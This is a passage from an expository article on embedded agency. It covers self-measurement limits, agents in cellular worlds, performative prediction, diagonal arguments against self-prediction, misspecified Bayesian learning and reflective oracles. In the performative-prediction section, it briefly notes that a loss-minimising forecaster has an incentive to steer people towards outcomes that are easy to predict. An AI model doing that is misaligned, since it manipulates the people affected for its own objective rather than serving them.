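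Few agents need to predict every cell. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent smaller than its world has to use high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs. If a level is informationally closed in the sense of Rosas and colleagues, the agent can ignore the finer details without making its forecasts of that level any worse. Demski and Garrabrant are more concerned about agents that need several levels at once, because the models may contradict each other and the agent has to decide when to switch to a more detailed one.

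### What an observer cannot tell from inside

Even with a short description and plenty of time to calculate, an agent would not have complete knowledge of the present. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or random.

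The proof treats a measurement as a map from states of the whole system to states of the observer. If two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem and notes that at least one such pair exists whenever the observer and its surroundings are both nontrivial. In a classical system, the pair exists because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, as Emmy has fewer switches than her world.

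The theorem assumes that the observer is only part of the system and that its present state contains everything it knows. It also covers all the possible states of the system, including those that may never occur. This matters for an agent that tracks the even process with a parity bit. The process can be in A or B and the bit can be even or odd, so together they have four possible states. The agent can't distinguish "A with an even bit" from "B with an even bit", because its own state is the same in both. But once it has seen a 0 and updated its bit correctly, the second combination never occurs, and the agent knows the state of the process exactly.

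If a fault could flip the bit, both combinations would be possible again. The agent could not then tell at that moment whether its memory was correct, although a later observation might reveal the error. Breuer's theorem limits only knowledge of the present state, so it does not rule out discovering the error later.

The theorem also does not imply that the agent will predict badly. Two states that look the same from inside may lead to the same observations, and then confusing them does not increase the observation loss.

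Some physicists have tried to explain parts of quantum mechanics by the observer's position inside the system, but these proposals are contested. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, argues that a measuring device can't determine whether the joint state of itself and the measured object contains interference terms, a mark of quantum superposition. The device might therefore register a superposition as an ordinary random mixture. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, uses similar limits to explain the random outcomes of individual measurements. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes part of Breuer's reasoning, arguing that an observer can examine individual results as well as their statistics. Realpe-Gómez (2020), in *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective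 can entail quantum dynamics*, models a scientist and an experiment as a loop in which each affects the other. If the scientist's part in the loop can't be ignored, the experiment's probabilities no longer follow the usual Markovian update, and the equations take a form analogous to quantum dynamics. This similarity is not enough to show that quantum behavior comes from embedded observation.

### Agents made of cells

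In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent in a big world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy, so it should keep adapting an approximate one, like the agent that relearned electricity prices each season. Researchers usually build this idea into experiments by capping the agent's memory, computation or energy use. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps can be arbitrary and make it harder to study the benefits of larger agents. They instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

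These worlds are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation. They are also uniformly local, meaning every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighborhood. Conway's Game of Life has both properties. An agent in such a world is a finite set of cells that works as an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states. Some cells receive its input, some store its state, and some carry its output.

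Lewandowski and colleagues prove that this agent faces a POMDP. The hidden state is the entire grid, including the agent's own cells, and the agent observes only its input cells. This POMDP has infinitely many states, so limits that depend on the number of hidden states, such as log2 n in the short-memory theorem, guarantee nothing here.

The proof requires a boundary between the agent and everything else. For some number of steps k, the input cells must be exactly the outside cells that determine the agent's internal state over those k steps. In Life, an agent with a 100×100 block of internal cells would need all 404 cells around it as inputs for k = 1, and all 4,400 cells in a ring ten cells thick for k = 10. An agent with a few sensors and a wall around everything else would not generally meet this condition, because the wall is also made of cells and a glider might break it. Demski and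 Garrabrant listed Emmy's lack of well-defined input and output channels as the first of the differences, and the proof assumes that this difficulty does not arise.

An agent with n two-valued internal cells has at most 2^n internal states, which limits its capacity. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 2^n steps and then repeat itself. With ten cells, it can't produce a pattern that takes more than 1,024 steps to repeat. With 10,000 cells, the limit is about 10^3010 steps, which is too large to matter in practice.

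A finite agent outside the world would face the same bound. But an embedded agent can't escape this limit by growing, because the world always has more capacity than any agent it contains. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that an agent needs some minimum number of cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state. It therefore can't generally observe or change its world at the finest scale.

### Measuring how much an agent adapts

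Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal that gives an agent a reason to keep learning however large it is. They call it interactivity and define it as

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior | past behavior).

Behavior includes both inputs and outputs, and the future covers a fixed number of steps. K is the algorithmic complexity of a sequence, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In the second term, the program also has access to the agent's past behavior.

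An agent's interactivity is high only when its future is complex but its past contains much of the information needed to reproduce that future. An agent that always receives and outputs 0 has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple to describe. An agent that outputs a million coin tosses also has almost none, because its past doesn't help to describe the next million. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that, apart from constants, the highest interactivity an agent can achieve lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, so a larger agent can always achieve more.

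They suggest, speculatively, that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation. A music box that stores 1,000 random bits and plays them in a loop is a counterexample. Describing its future output from scratch takes about 1,000 bits, but someone with a recording of one full cycle needs almost none. The music box therefore has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits, close to the maximum its capacity allows, even though it never adapts.

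The proof of the upper limit also has a problem, because it assumes that the agent generates all of its behavior, while the definition of interactivity counts inputs as behavior too. If an agent with almost no memory listened to a music box that repeated a million random bits, the agent's interactivity would be about a million bits, far above its capacity. The limit is more reliable when the agent produces its own inputs.

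Algorithmic complexity is generally uncomputable, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors in practice. They compare a predictor that stops learning now with an identical one that continues, and score the agent by how much larger the first one's errors are. The music box would score zero once the predictor had learned its tune.

An agent that stopped updating its predictor would also score zero, since the two predictors would then be the same. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This follows largely from how they define the score, so it doesn't show that an agent with some other goal would need to learn forever.

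In one experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network calculates each action from the previous one, and a linear predictor forecasts future actions. The researchers trained the network to choose actions that the predictor would get wrong if it stopped learning but right if it kept learning.

A deep linear network sustained its score by producing waves whose pattern kept changing. Its score rose slightly with width and much more with depth. The score of a deep network with standard nonlinear units collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear predictor may have given the linear network an advantage, so the result might not extend to other predictors.

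The agent controls everything it observes, but it has only partial information because its score depends on the predictor's parameters, which change as it learns and which it doesn't directly observe. The experiment shows that hidden variables can arise from the agent's own learning, even when there is no outside world to observe.

### The world as memory

Being inside the world also gives an agent somewhere to store information. Suppose an agent has to check whether a stream of inputs contains as many 0s as 1s. No finite automaton can do this for streams of every length using its internal state alone, because the difference between the counts can exceed any number it can store. But if the agent can move, it can leave a stone at its starting point, step east for every 1 and west for every 0, and check whether it ends up back at the stone.

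Lewandowski and colleagues' capacity bound applies only to the agent's internal state, so it doesn't rule out an agent using its surroundings as extra memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape to write on. If an agent can reliably use its surroundings as a tape, being inside a large world greatly increases what it can compute.

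Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study when an agent's surroundings can reduce the memory it needs in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader who sees a folded page corner knows she must have seen the page unfolded before. They prove that if a history of more than one observation contains an artifact, it can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about the next observation. The agent can leave out the earlier observation because the artifact already implies it.

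The theorem is about the number of observations, so it doesn't show how many bits of memory the agent saves. It also requires the artifact to be completely reliable, and Martin and colleagues leave the case of partial evidence to future work.

Researchers trained agents to find a goal on a 13×13 grid. Each location had a faint, distinct pattern of noise, and an agent could see at most the 3×3 block of locations around it. The researchers compared agents of different sizes with and without a visible path to the goal, and ran each test 30 times. When the shortest path was visible, a simple Q-learning agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without the path, such agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal.

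This comparison doesn't isolate memory very well. The researchers drew the path, so it gave the agent information about the goal that the agent had never had and so could not have remembered. Random paths and geometric landmarks also allowed some smaller agents to match larger ones. Martin and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents were not simply following paths, but the marks may have helped by making locations easier to tell apart. In that case, the benefit came from better observations, which reduced the need for memory.

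A further experiment tested external memory more directly because the agent made the path itself, by leaving a visible trail that gradually faded. The trail increased total reward for agents of nearly every size, but only the agent with 256 weights clearly matched a larger agent without a trail. The agents learned to benefit from this memory without any reward for leaving or following trails.

External memory has drawbacks that internal memory may not. The agent has to be in the right place to read it, and other things in the world can change it. External memory also doesn't overcome Breuer's limit, since an agent and its notes together are still only part of the world. In the last experiment, the trail eventually faded into the background, so the agent lost its record of old visits much as it would have with a sliding window.

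## Can an agent predict a world that reacts to its predictions?

An agent's forecasts can change its surroundings, just as a trail does. Suppose a traffic service announces every evening the probability that a certain road will be jammed the next morning. Drivers who expect a jam take another route, so the announcement changes the chance of a jam. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a more serious example, in which a forecast that a disease will spread leads to public health measures that stop it, so the forecast may look wrong in hindsight.

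If the world reacts only to past forecasts, the agent faces an ordinary memory problem. Let p be the probability that the service announced yesterday, and suppose that drivers react a day late, so the chance of a jam tomorrow is 0.9 − 0.6p. The service and the road are jointly Markovian, because their joint state includes yesterday's forecast. But if the service doesn't store its forecasts, the traffic it observes depends on history. Suppose it announces 0.3 or 0.7 at random as a test. The chance of a jam is then 0.72 after the lower forecast and 0.48 after the higher one. Without a record of which it announced, the service's best estimate is 0.6, and its memory loss is 0.044 bits per day.

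Storing the forecasts removes this loss, but an agent can't store everything about itself that affects the world. Breuer's theorem implies that it can't even distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, point out that gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range, so the physical process of making a forecast always has some effect on other things. The traffic service can't ignore this effect, though an astronomer predicting Jupiter's orbit can.

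If drivers react to the current forecast, remembering past forecasts isn't enough. The service has to announce a number that will still be right after drivers react to it.

### A machine that does the opposite

Sometimes no such number exists. Suppose that a predictor has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at noon, to forecast which digit a machine will print at one o'clock. The machine reads the slip and prints the other digit. Let P be the forecast and A the digit that the machine prints. The forecast is correct if P = A, but the machine ensures that A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore have to satisfy

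P = not-P,

and neither digit does.

This is a diagonal argument, named after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. Cantor constructed a sequence that differs from the first on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The machine similarly differs from every predictor in the one place where that predictor forecasts it.

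The argument works no matter how much the predictor knows or how fast it calculates. It assumes only that the machine receives the forecast in time and always does the opposite, which a very simple program could do. Ismael also considers it easy to show that such a device is physically possible, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*.

The problem remains if the predictor announces probabilities. Suppose the machine prints whichever digit the predictor considers less likely, or 0 if the predictor gives them equal odds. The predictor then loses at least one bit, and exactly one only if it announces 50–50. An observer who sees the slip but doesn't tell the machine its own forecast loses nothing. The gap is therefore at least one bit per forecast, and better sensors or more memory can't reduce it. All of it counts as model loss, even though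 the predictor may have no false beliefs. Once it has decided what to write, it can work out which digit the machine will print, but it can't announce that digit as its forecast.

### How a forecaster can escape

The machine's behavior may still be completely determined. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer, the machine will print 1, and anyone who knows both mechanisms can deduce this in advance. Rummens and Cuypers explain why an outside observer can succeed where the predictor fails by counting equations. The laws of the world already determine the prediction P and the machine's output A, so requiring P = A adds a third condition on two quantities that are already fixed. An outside observer's forecast is separate from P and can match A because it doesn't affect A.

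A predictor inside the world can sometimes avoid this problem in a similar way, by keeping its forecast secret. Michael Scriven pointed out in 1965 that this fails if the machine can calculate the forecast itself, and he imagined a system with the same information and computing ability as its predictor. Against such a system, a predictor that chose its secret forecast by tossing a coin would be right half the time. Tossing a coin doesn't help a predictor that has to announce a definite digit, because the machine reads the result of the toss.

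The argument also depends on the machine being contrary. If it prints whatever the slip says, every forecast is correct.

Some critics objected that the result depends on whether the predictor or the machine calculates faster, since a predictor that could keep revising its forecast might wait until the machine had no time to react. Rummens and Cuypers avoid this objection by fixing the time of the forecast in advance and leaving the machine time to respond. They argue that a forecast made at the last possible instant hardly counts as a prediction.

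### Popper and MacKay

In 1950, Karl Popper tried to show that a physical predictor can't fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers divide his case into three arguments. In one, Popper argues that a predictor can't describe its own act of describing, and in another, that it can't contain enough information about itself. Both arguments concern limits on capacity. The quine described earlier shows that a description can include itself without an endless series of copies.

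Popper's other argument uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. He argued that because the computer can't settle the mathematical question, it can't make the physical prediction either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a computer built to answer mathematical questions with an error message could easily predict that it would display that message.

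Popper used such limits to argue against "scientific" determinism, the view that science could in principle predict everything from within the world. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), he held that nobody inside the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. Izolda Takács goes further, arguing that an omniscient predictor can't exist even in an abstract sense and that scientific determinism therefore contradicts itself. The contradiction arises only if the forecast is part of the world it describes, because a contrary machine can't defy a forecast that has no physical connection with it.

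Donald MacKay applied a related argument to human choice in 1960. He assumed that a person's choice follows mechanically from the state of her brain, so a scientist who knew that state could predict it. But if she believed the scientist's forecast, her brain would be in a different state, and the forecast, which was based on the earlier state, might be wrong. MacKay concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, and he thought this left room for free will in a deterministic world.

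His conclusion relies on an unusually strict standard of truth, under which a forecast is true only if it would be correct whether or not anyone told the person about it, and whether or not she believed it. Rummens and Cuypers object that her choice may depend on what she hears and believes, just as it depends on other earlier events. A scientist who doesn't tell her the forecast can still be right. They also reject the link between this kind of unpredictability and freedom, since a machine that nobody would call free can be unpredictable in the same way, and a person who freely helps a neighbor may be easy to predict.

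MacKay's argument identifies a real difficulty for forecasters. A forecast can be correct if people believe it and wrong if they don't, so its accuracy may depend on the forecaster's reputation. The traffic service would need to know how many drivers trusted it and how those drivers would react.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a more general result that doesn't require a contrary machine. He considers all possible histories of the universe and a device inside it. The device's setup includes the question it has to answer, and it answers yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

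Every device has at least one quantity that it can't infer, namely its own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guaranteed a correct response to the question "Is your answer no?", but both "yes" and "no" would be wrong.

In a deterministic world, we can turn this into a question about the future. We take all the states of the universe at 11 o'clock in which the device's answer is "yes", and use the laws of physics to find the states they lead to at noon. Some time before 11, we ask the device whether the universe will be outside these noon states. It can't be certain to answer correctly, because its answer helps determine whether the universe will be in one of them.

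Wolpert's second theorem concerns two devices that can be set up independently, so that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. They can't both infer each other's answers:

1. If the first device can infer the second's answer, some setup guarantees that the first gives the same answer as the second.
2. If the second can infer the first's answer, some setup guarantees that the second gives the opposite answer to the first.
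3. Both setups can occur together, and the two answers would then have to be the same and different.

These theorems make no assumptions about the laws of physics or the devices' computing power. They hold even if a device answers after the event, or if someone programs the correct answer into it beforehand. The proofs are short, and *Laplace's Demon* (2014) describes Wolpert's argument as a variation on Cantor's. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert calls some of the proofs "almost trivial" and says that they are interesting for what they imply.

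Wolpert's theorems support a narrower conclusion than his claim that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong about prediction in a clockwork universe. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. The theorems don't apply if that intellect is outside the universe. They also concern guarantees, so they don't show how often a device must be wrong. As Wolpert notes, for any given quantity there is some device that can infer it, and users may not care about the quantities their device can't infer. For example, a device that fails only on questions about its own answers could still forecast the weather very well.

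His definition also counts being right by accident as inference. This strengthens the impossibility theorems, since even accidental success can't be guaranteed for every quantity. But it weakens the positive results, because a device that infers something in this sense may not understand or calculate anything about it.

Wolpert also rejects an earlier philosophical claim that a prediction about a person's future can't account for how learning it will affect her. Engineers routinely design controllers that allow for the effects of their own outputs, and a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effects of its predictions.

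### Finding a forecast that remains correct

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can account for these reactions. Simon studied elections, where a poll may encourage voters to support the leading candidate or the underdog.

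Let f(p) be the chance of an event when the forecaster announces probability p. A self-consistent forecast satisfies

p = f(p).

If f is continuous, at least one such forecast exists. The actual chance f(p) can't be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so the difference f(p) − p must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several quantities at once.

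Suppose drivers now react to the current traffic forecast, so that when the service announces a probability p of a jam, the actual chance is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. The chance is 0.9 if the service announces that a jam is impossible and 0.3 if it announces that one is certain. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives p = 0.5625. When the service announces this number, jams occur 56.25 per cent of the time, and its model loss is zero.

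A service that doesn't know how drivers react could try to find this forecast by repeated correction. It announces a probability for long enough to measure how often jams occur, then announces the measured frequency. The table compares the results with those for drivers who react more strongly, where the chance of a jam is 1.25 − 1.5p, limited to between 0 and 1.

| Corrections | Forecast when f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p | Forecast when f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p |
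|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.564 | 1.000 |

Each correction multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by the slope of f. With a slope of −0.6, this distance shrinks by 40 per cent each time and the forecast converges. With a slope of −1.5, it grows by half each time until the forecast reaches 0 or 1, and the forecast then alternates between the two forever.

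A forecast of 0.5 is still self-consistent in the second case, so the drivers are not inherently unpredictable. The original procedure fails because it overcorrects. If the service instead moves only halfway from its old forecast to the measured frequency, each correction reduces its distance from 0.5 to a quarter of what it was.

If drivers react a day late, the second column instead shows the true chances of a jam on successive days, provided that the service always announces the correct chance. A service that remembers its last forecast can therefore be right every day while its forecasts cause the road to alternate between certain jams and no jams.

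### When people react to a threshold

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the objection that social reactions are rarely continuous. Decision-makers often use thresholds. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counselors who offer extra help to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level.

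Suppose the city opens an extra lane whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 0.5. The actual chance is 0.2 with the extra lane and 0.8 without it. No single number can then be an accurate forecast, because the actual chance is 0.8 if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and 0.2 if it is higher.

The service can make its forecasts match outcomes on average by randomising near the threshold. If it announces 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability, its average forecast is 0.5, and jams occur half the time. If the chance of a jam were instead 0.7 after the lower forecast and 0.1 after the higher one, the service would have to announce the lower number about two-thirds of the time. Reflective oracles, which the next section explains, also use randomness to avoid such contradictions.

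This is a weaker kind of accuracy. A driver who rounds the forecasts to the nearest per cent will find them right on average, but one who looks at the third decimal place can predict jams much better, because jams occur 80 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0.499 and 20 per cent of the time after 0.501. Using those frequencies as forecasts would give an average log loss of 0.72 bits, compared with about one bit for the service's own forecasts.

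Perdomo proves that an agent can find such randomised forecasts without knowing how people will react. He uses algorithms that stay calibrated on average against any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. One of these, K29, uses the errors of the agent's previous forecasts (outcome minus forecast). For each probability it might announce, it adds up these errors, giving more weight to forecasts close to that probability. It announces 1 if the total is positive at 1, 0 if the total is negative at 0, and otherwise a probability where the total is zero.

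Whatever happens next, the new error can't reinforce the accumulated errors at that point. The total error therefore grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average error shrinks towards zero. To get a single forecasting rule, the agent runs the algorithm for n rounds and then chooses at random among the n rules it used.

The last step assumes that the world reacts only to the current forecast and the other information available at the time. If earlier forecasts have lasting effects, the agent may apply the final rule in a different world from the one in which it tested the rule. The guarantee for the original sequence holds without this assumption. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes a similar point about its online method, which allows each outcome to depend on the whole history.

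### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). The paper considers models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. A lender, for instance, may offer a higher interest rate to a borrower whom its model rates as risky, making it harder for her to repay. The lender then trains a new model on the resulting data, and using that model changes the data again.

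A model is performatively stable if no alternative would do better on the data that results from using that model. Retraining a stable model therefore doesn't change it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that would result from its own use. Stability can be checked with existing data, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would have reacted to models that nobody has used.

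Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With squared error, γ and β are equal in the traffic example, and ε is the absolute value of the slope of f. The condition therefore holds when that slope is −0.6 but not when it is −1.5. It also rules out thresholds, where a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in the outcome.

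A stable forecast need not be optimal. In the first traffic example, the stable forecast of 0.5625 has an average squared error of 0.2461. Announcing 0.545 reduces this slightly, to 0.2455, even though the actual chance of a jam is then 0.573. The error falls because the lower forecast makes the traffic slightly more predictable.

In an example from Perdomo, the difference is much larger. The event's actual chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is at most 0.5, and one point below it otherwise. Randomising near 0.5 gives forecasts that are right on average, but their squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this world. If the agent announced 0, the event would occur 1 per cent of the time, and the squared error would be 0.01. Log loss would be infinite if the agent announced 0 and the event occurred, but announcing 1 per cent would give an average loss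 of only about 0.15 bits, compared with one bit near 0.5.

Retraining can converge to a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so retraining converges, but the stable model it reaches has the highest possible loss. An agent that wants to minimize its loss therefore has a reason to steer the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict, which may not be good for anyone else. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms whose predictions strongly influence people can steer those people towards whatever is most profitable.

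### Several forecasts that come true

Forecasts that lead to different outcomes may be equally accurate. Suppose that a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the announced probability of failure is below 50 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance otherwise, because a worrying forecast leads depositors to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 90 per cent would each match the chance of failure they produce. Both have an expected log loss of 0.469 bits and an expected squared error of 0.09, so a forecaster scored on either measure has no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank usually survives.

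Retraining doesn't settle the question either. A forecaster that starts at 0.4 will observe a failure rate of 10 per cent and move to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.6 will move to 0.9. Both forecasts will then match the data, and neither forecaster will see evidence that a different first forecast would have led to the opposite result. A forecaster that forgets where it started may also mistake the effect of its own announcement for a fact about the bank.

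## How can an agent learn when the true world is not among its hypotheses?

A forecaster that mistakes the effect of its own announcement for a fact about a bank is missing a hypothesis. More data won't add it, because Bayesian learning only shifts belief among the hypotheses the agent started with. Realizability is the assumption that the true world is one of these hypotheses. If the agent also gives the true world positive prior weight, its prior contains a grain of truth.

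### What a grain of truth guarantees

A Bayesian predictor averages the forecasts of its hypotheses, weighted by its current belief in each. Suppose that hypothesis P has prior weight w. The agent then gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that P gives it, because the other hypotheses can only add to the total. The log loss over the whole sequence is minus the logarithm of this probability, so

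agent's total loss ≤ P's total loss + log2(1/w).

If P is the true law and the agent gives it prior weight w, the agent's total excess loss over a predictor that uses P from the start and has the same history is at most log2(1/w) bits. A prior weight of 1 in 1,000 limits the excess to about 10 bits, however many steps the agent predicts. Over a million steps, that averages at most 0.00001 bits per step.

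Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth even if the world is non-Markovian or its behavior changes over time, provided that the agent has a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives the true world nonzero probability.

An agent can sometimes learn without giving the exact truth positive prior weight. For example, an agent that spreads its prior evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives no single bias positive weight. Its total excess loss grows without limit, but only as half the logarithm of the number of tosses, so the average excess loss per toss shrinks to zero. For a coin with a bias of 0.37, the total is about 9 bits after a million tosses.

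The guarantee covers only what the agent observes. If an agent wrongly believes that some action would be disastrous, it may never try that action and so never correct the belief. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main obstacle to proving that Bayesian agents learn to act well.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

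Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a stream of bits. Each bit is 1 with probability 1/3 under the first hypothesis and 2/3 under the second. The agent starts with even odds, and the actual stream is 1 0 1 0 1 0 and so on.

The agent's first forecast is 1/2, so it loses one bit. It then sees a 1, which is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so its belief in the second rises to 2/3. It now gives another 1 a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The next bit is 0, which it gave a probability of 4/9, so it loses 1.170 bits. The 0 cancels the evidence from the 1, and the agent again considers the two hypotheses equally likely. This cycle repeats forever, and the agent loses 1.085 bits per step on average. It would lose 1 bit per step if it ignored the data and always forecast 1/2, and nothing if it knew that the bits alternate.

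The inequality above still holds. Each hypothesis also loses 1.085 bits per step on this stream, and the agent does as well as the better of them. Without realizability, matching the best hypothesis may be a very low standard.

Robert Berk proved a general result about such cases in 1966. He assumed that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that every hypothesis treats them that way. Under technical conditions on the hypotheses and the prior, belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which are also those with the lowest expected log loss. One condition is that the prior gives positive weight to every neighborhood of these hypotheses.

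If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, an agent may never settle on either. Suppose the same agent watches a fair coin. Each 1 doubles the odds in favor of 2/3 and each 0 halves them, so the odds depend only on how many more 1s than 0s have appeared. After 10,000 tosses, the two counts typically differ by about 80, so the agent gives odds of about 10^24 to one in favor of a false hypothesis. Later tosses will eventually reverse those odds, and they will keep reversing as the tosses continue.

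This agent could at least discover that something is wrong, because when it is nearly certain of either hypothesis, it expects an average loss of 0.918 bits per toss but its actual average is 1.085.

Other errors give no such warning. An agent that believes the even process is a coin of unknown bias will settle on a probability of 2/3 for a 1, because that is the long-run share of 1s. It loses 0.918 bits per step, as it expects to. Yet if the process starts in state A, the agent's running count of 1s is odd exactly when the process is in B. The agent's memory therefore contains the parity bit, but none of its hypotheses uses it, so the whole shortfall of 0.252 bits per step is model loss.

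The closest hypothesis may also be the wrong one to act on. Suppose a town has a dry year with probability 0.50, a wet year with probability 0.49 and a flood with probability 0.01. One hypothesis gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.50, 0.499 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The first has a divergence of 0.02 bits from the truth and the second 0.33 bits, so belief will concentrate on the first. But someone buying flood insurance needs the probability of a flood, which the first hypothesis understates tenfold.

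### Why AIXI has no hypothesis for its equal

A complete description of the world may be too big for an embedded agent to store, as Demski and Garrabrant argue. Even an agent with unlimited storage may lack a grain of truth if its world contains other agents that reason as well as it does.

AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable. A world whose events depend on the choices of a second AIXI is therefore not computable in general, so the first AIXI gives it no weight.

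Adding more powerful hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose AIXI and its hypotheses could all use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A machine with this device can predict ordinary programs but can't generally predict other machines that have it (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015, *Reflective Oracles*).

The same mismatch exists with finite resources. Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI, which considers programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. The agent itself needs about t·2^l steps per decision. If l is 100 and t is a million, this is about 10^36 steps, so none of the programs it considers can run long enough to simulate another agent like it.

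Fallenstein and colleagues use the game of Matching Pennies to show why computing power is not the only issue. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first would foresee this and choose tails too. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither calculation ever finishes.

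### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve this with a different imaginary device, a reflective oracle. An agent can ask it whether a machine M, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom to randomize avoids the contradictions of self-reference. For example, a machine might ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong because the machine would never output 1, and if it always answered no, it would also be wrong because the machine would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes 70 per cent of the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly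 0.3, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy these conditions for every machine that is sure to halt with an output of 0 or 1.

An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose the better one with a single question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

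(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. It takes the second action if the answer is yes and the first if it is no. The agent doesn't need to run the machine, so it can reason about others like itself without an endless loop.

When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers could safely both keep left or both keep right, the oracle determines which they do, whereas real agents would have to establish a convention in some other way.

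The oracle makes an agent's probabilities correct, but a contrary machine that reads the agent's actual guess can still print the opposite digit.

### Players that learn about each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if all the players in an infinitely repeated game are Bayesian and each gives some weight to the others' actual strategies, they learn to predict one another and eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. This condition on the players' beliefs is called a grain of truth. It is hard to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

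Small classes of this kind are easy to find. Wyeth and colleagues describe one from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set day and defects from then on, or sooner if either player defects first. A player who is confident that her opponent will start defecting on day 10 may do best to start on day 9, and that strategy is also in the class.

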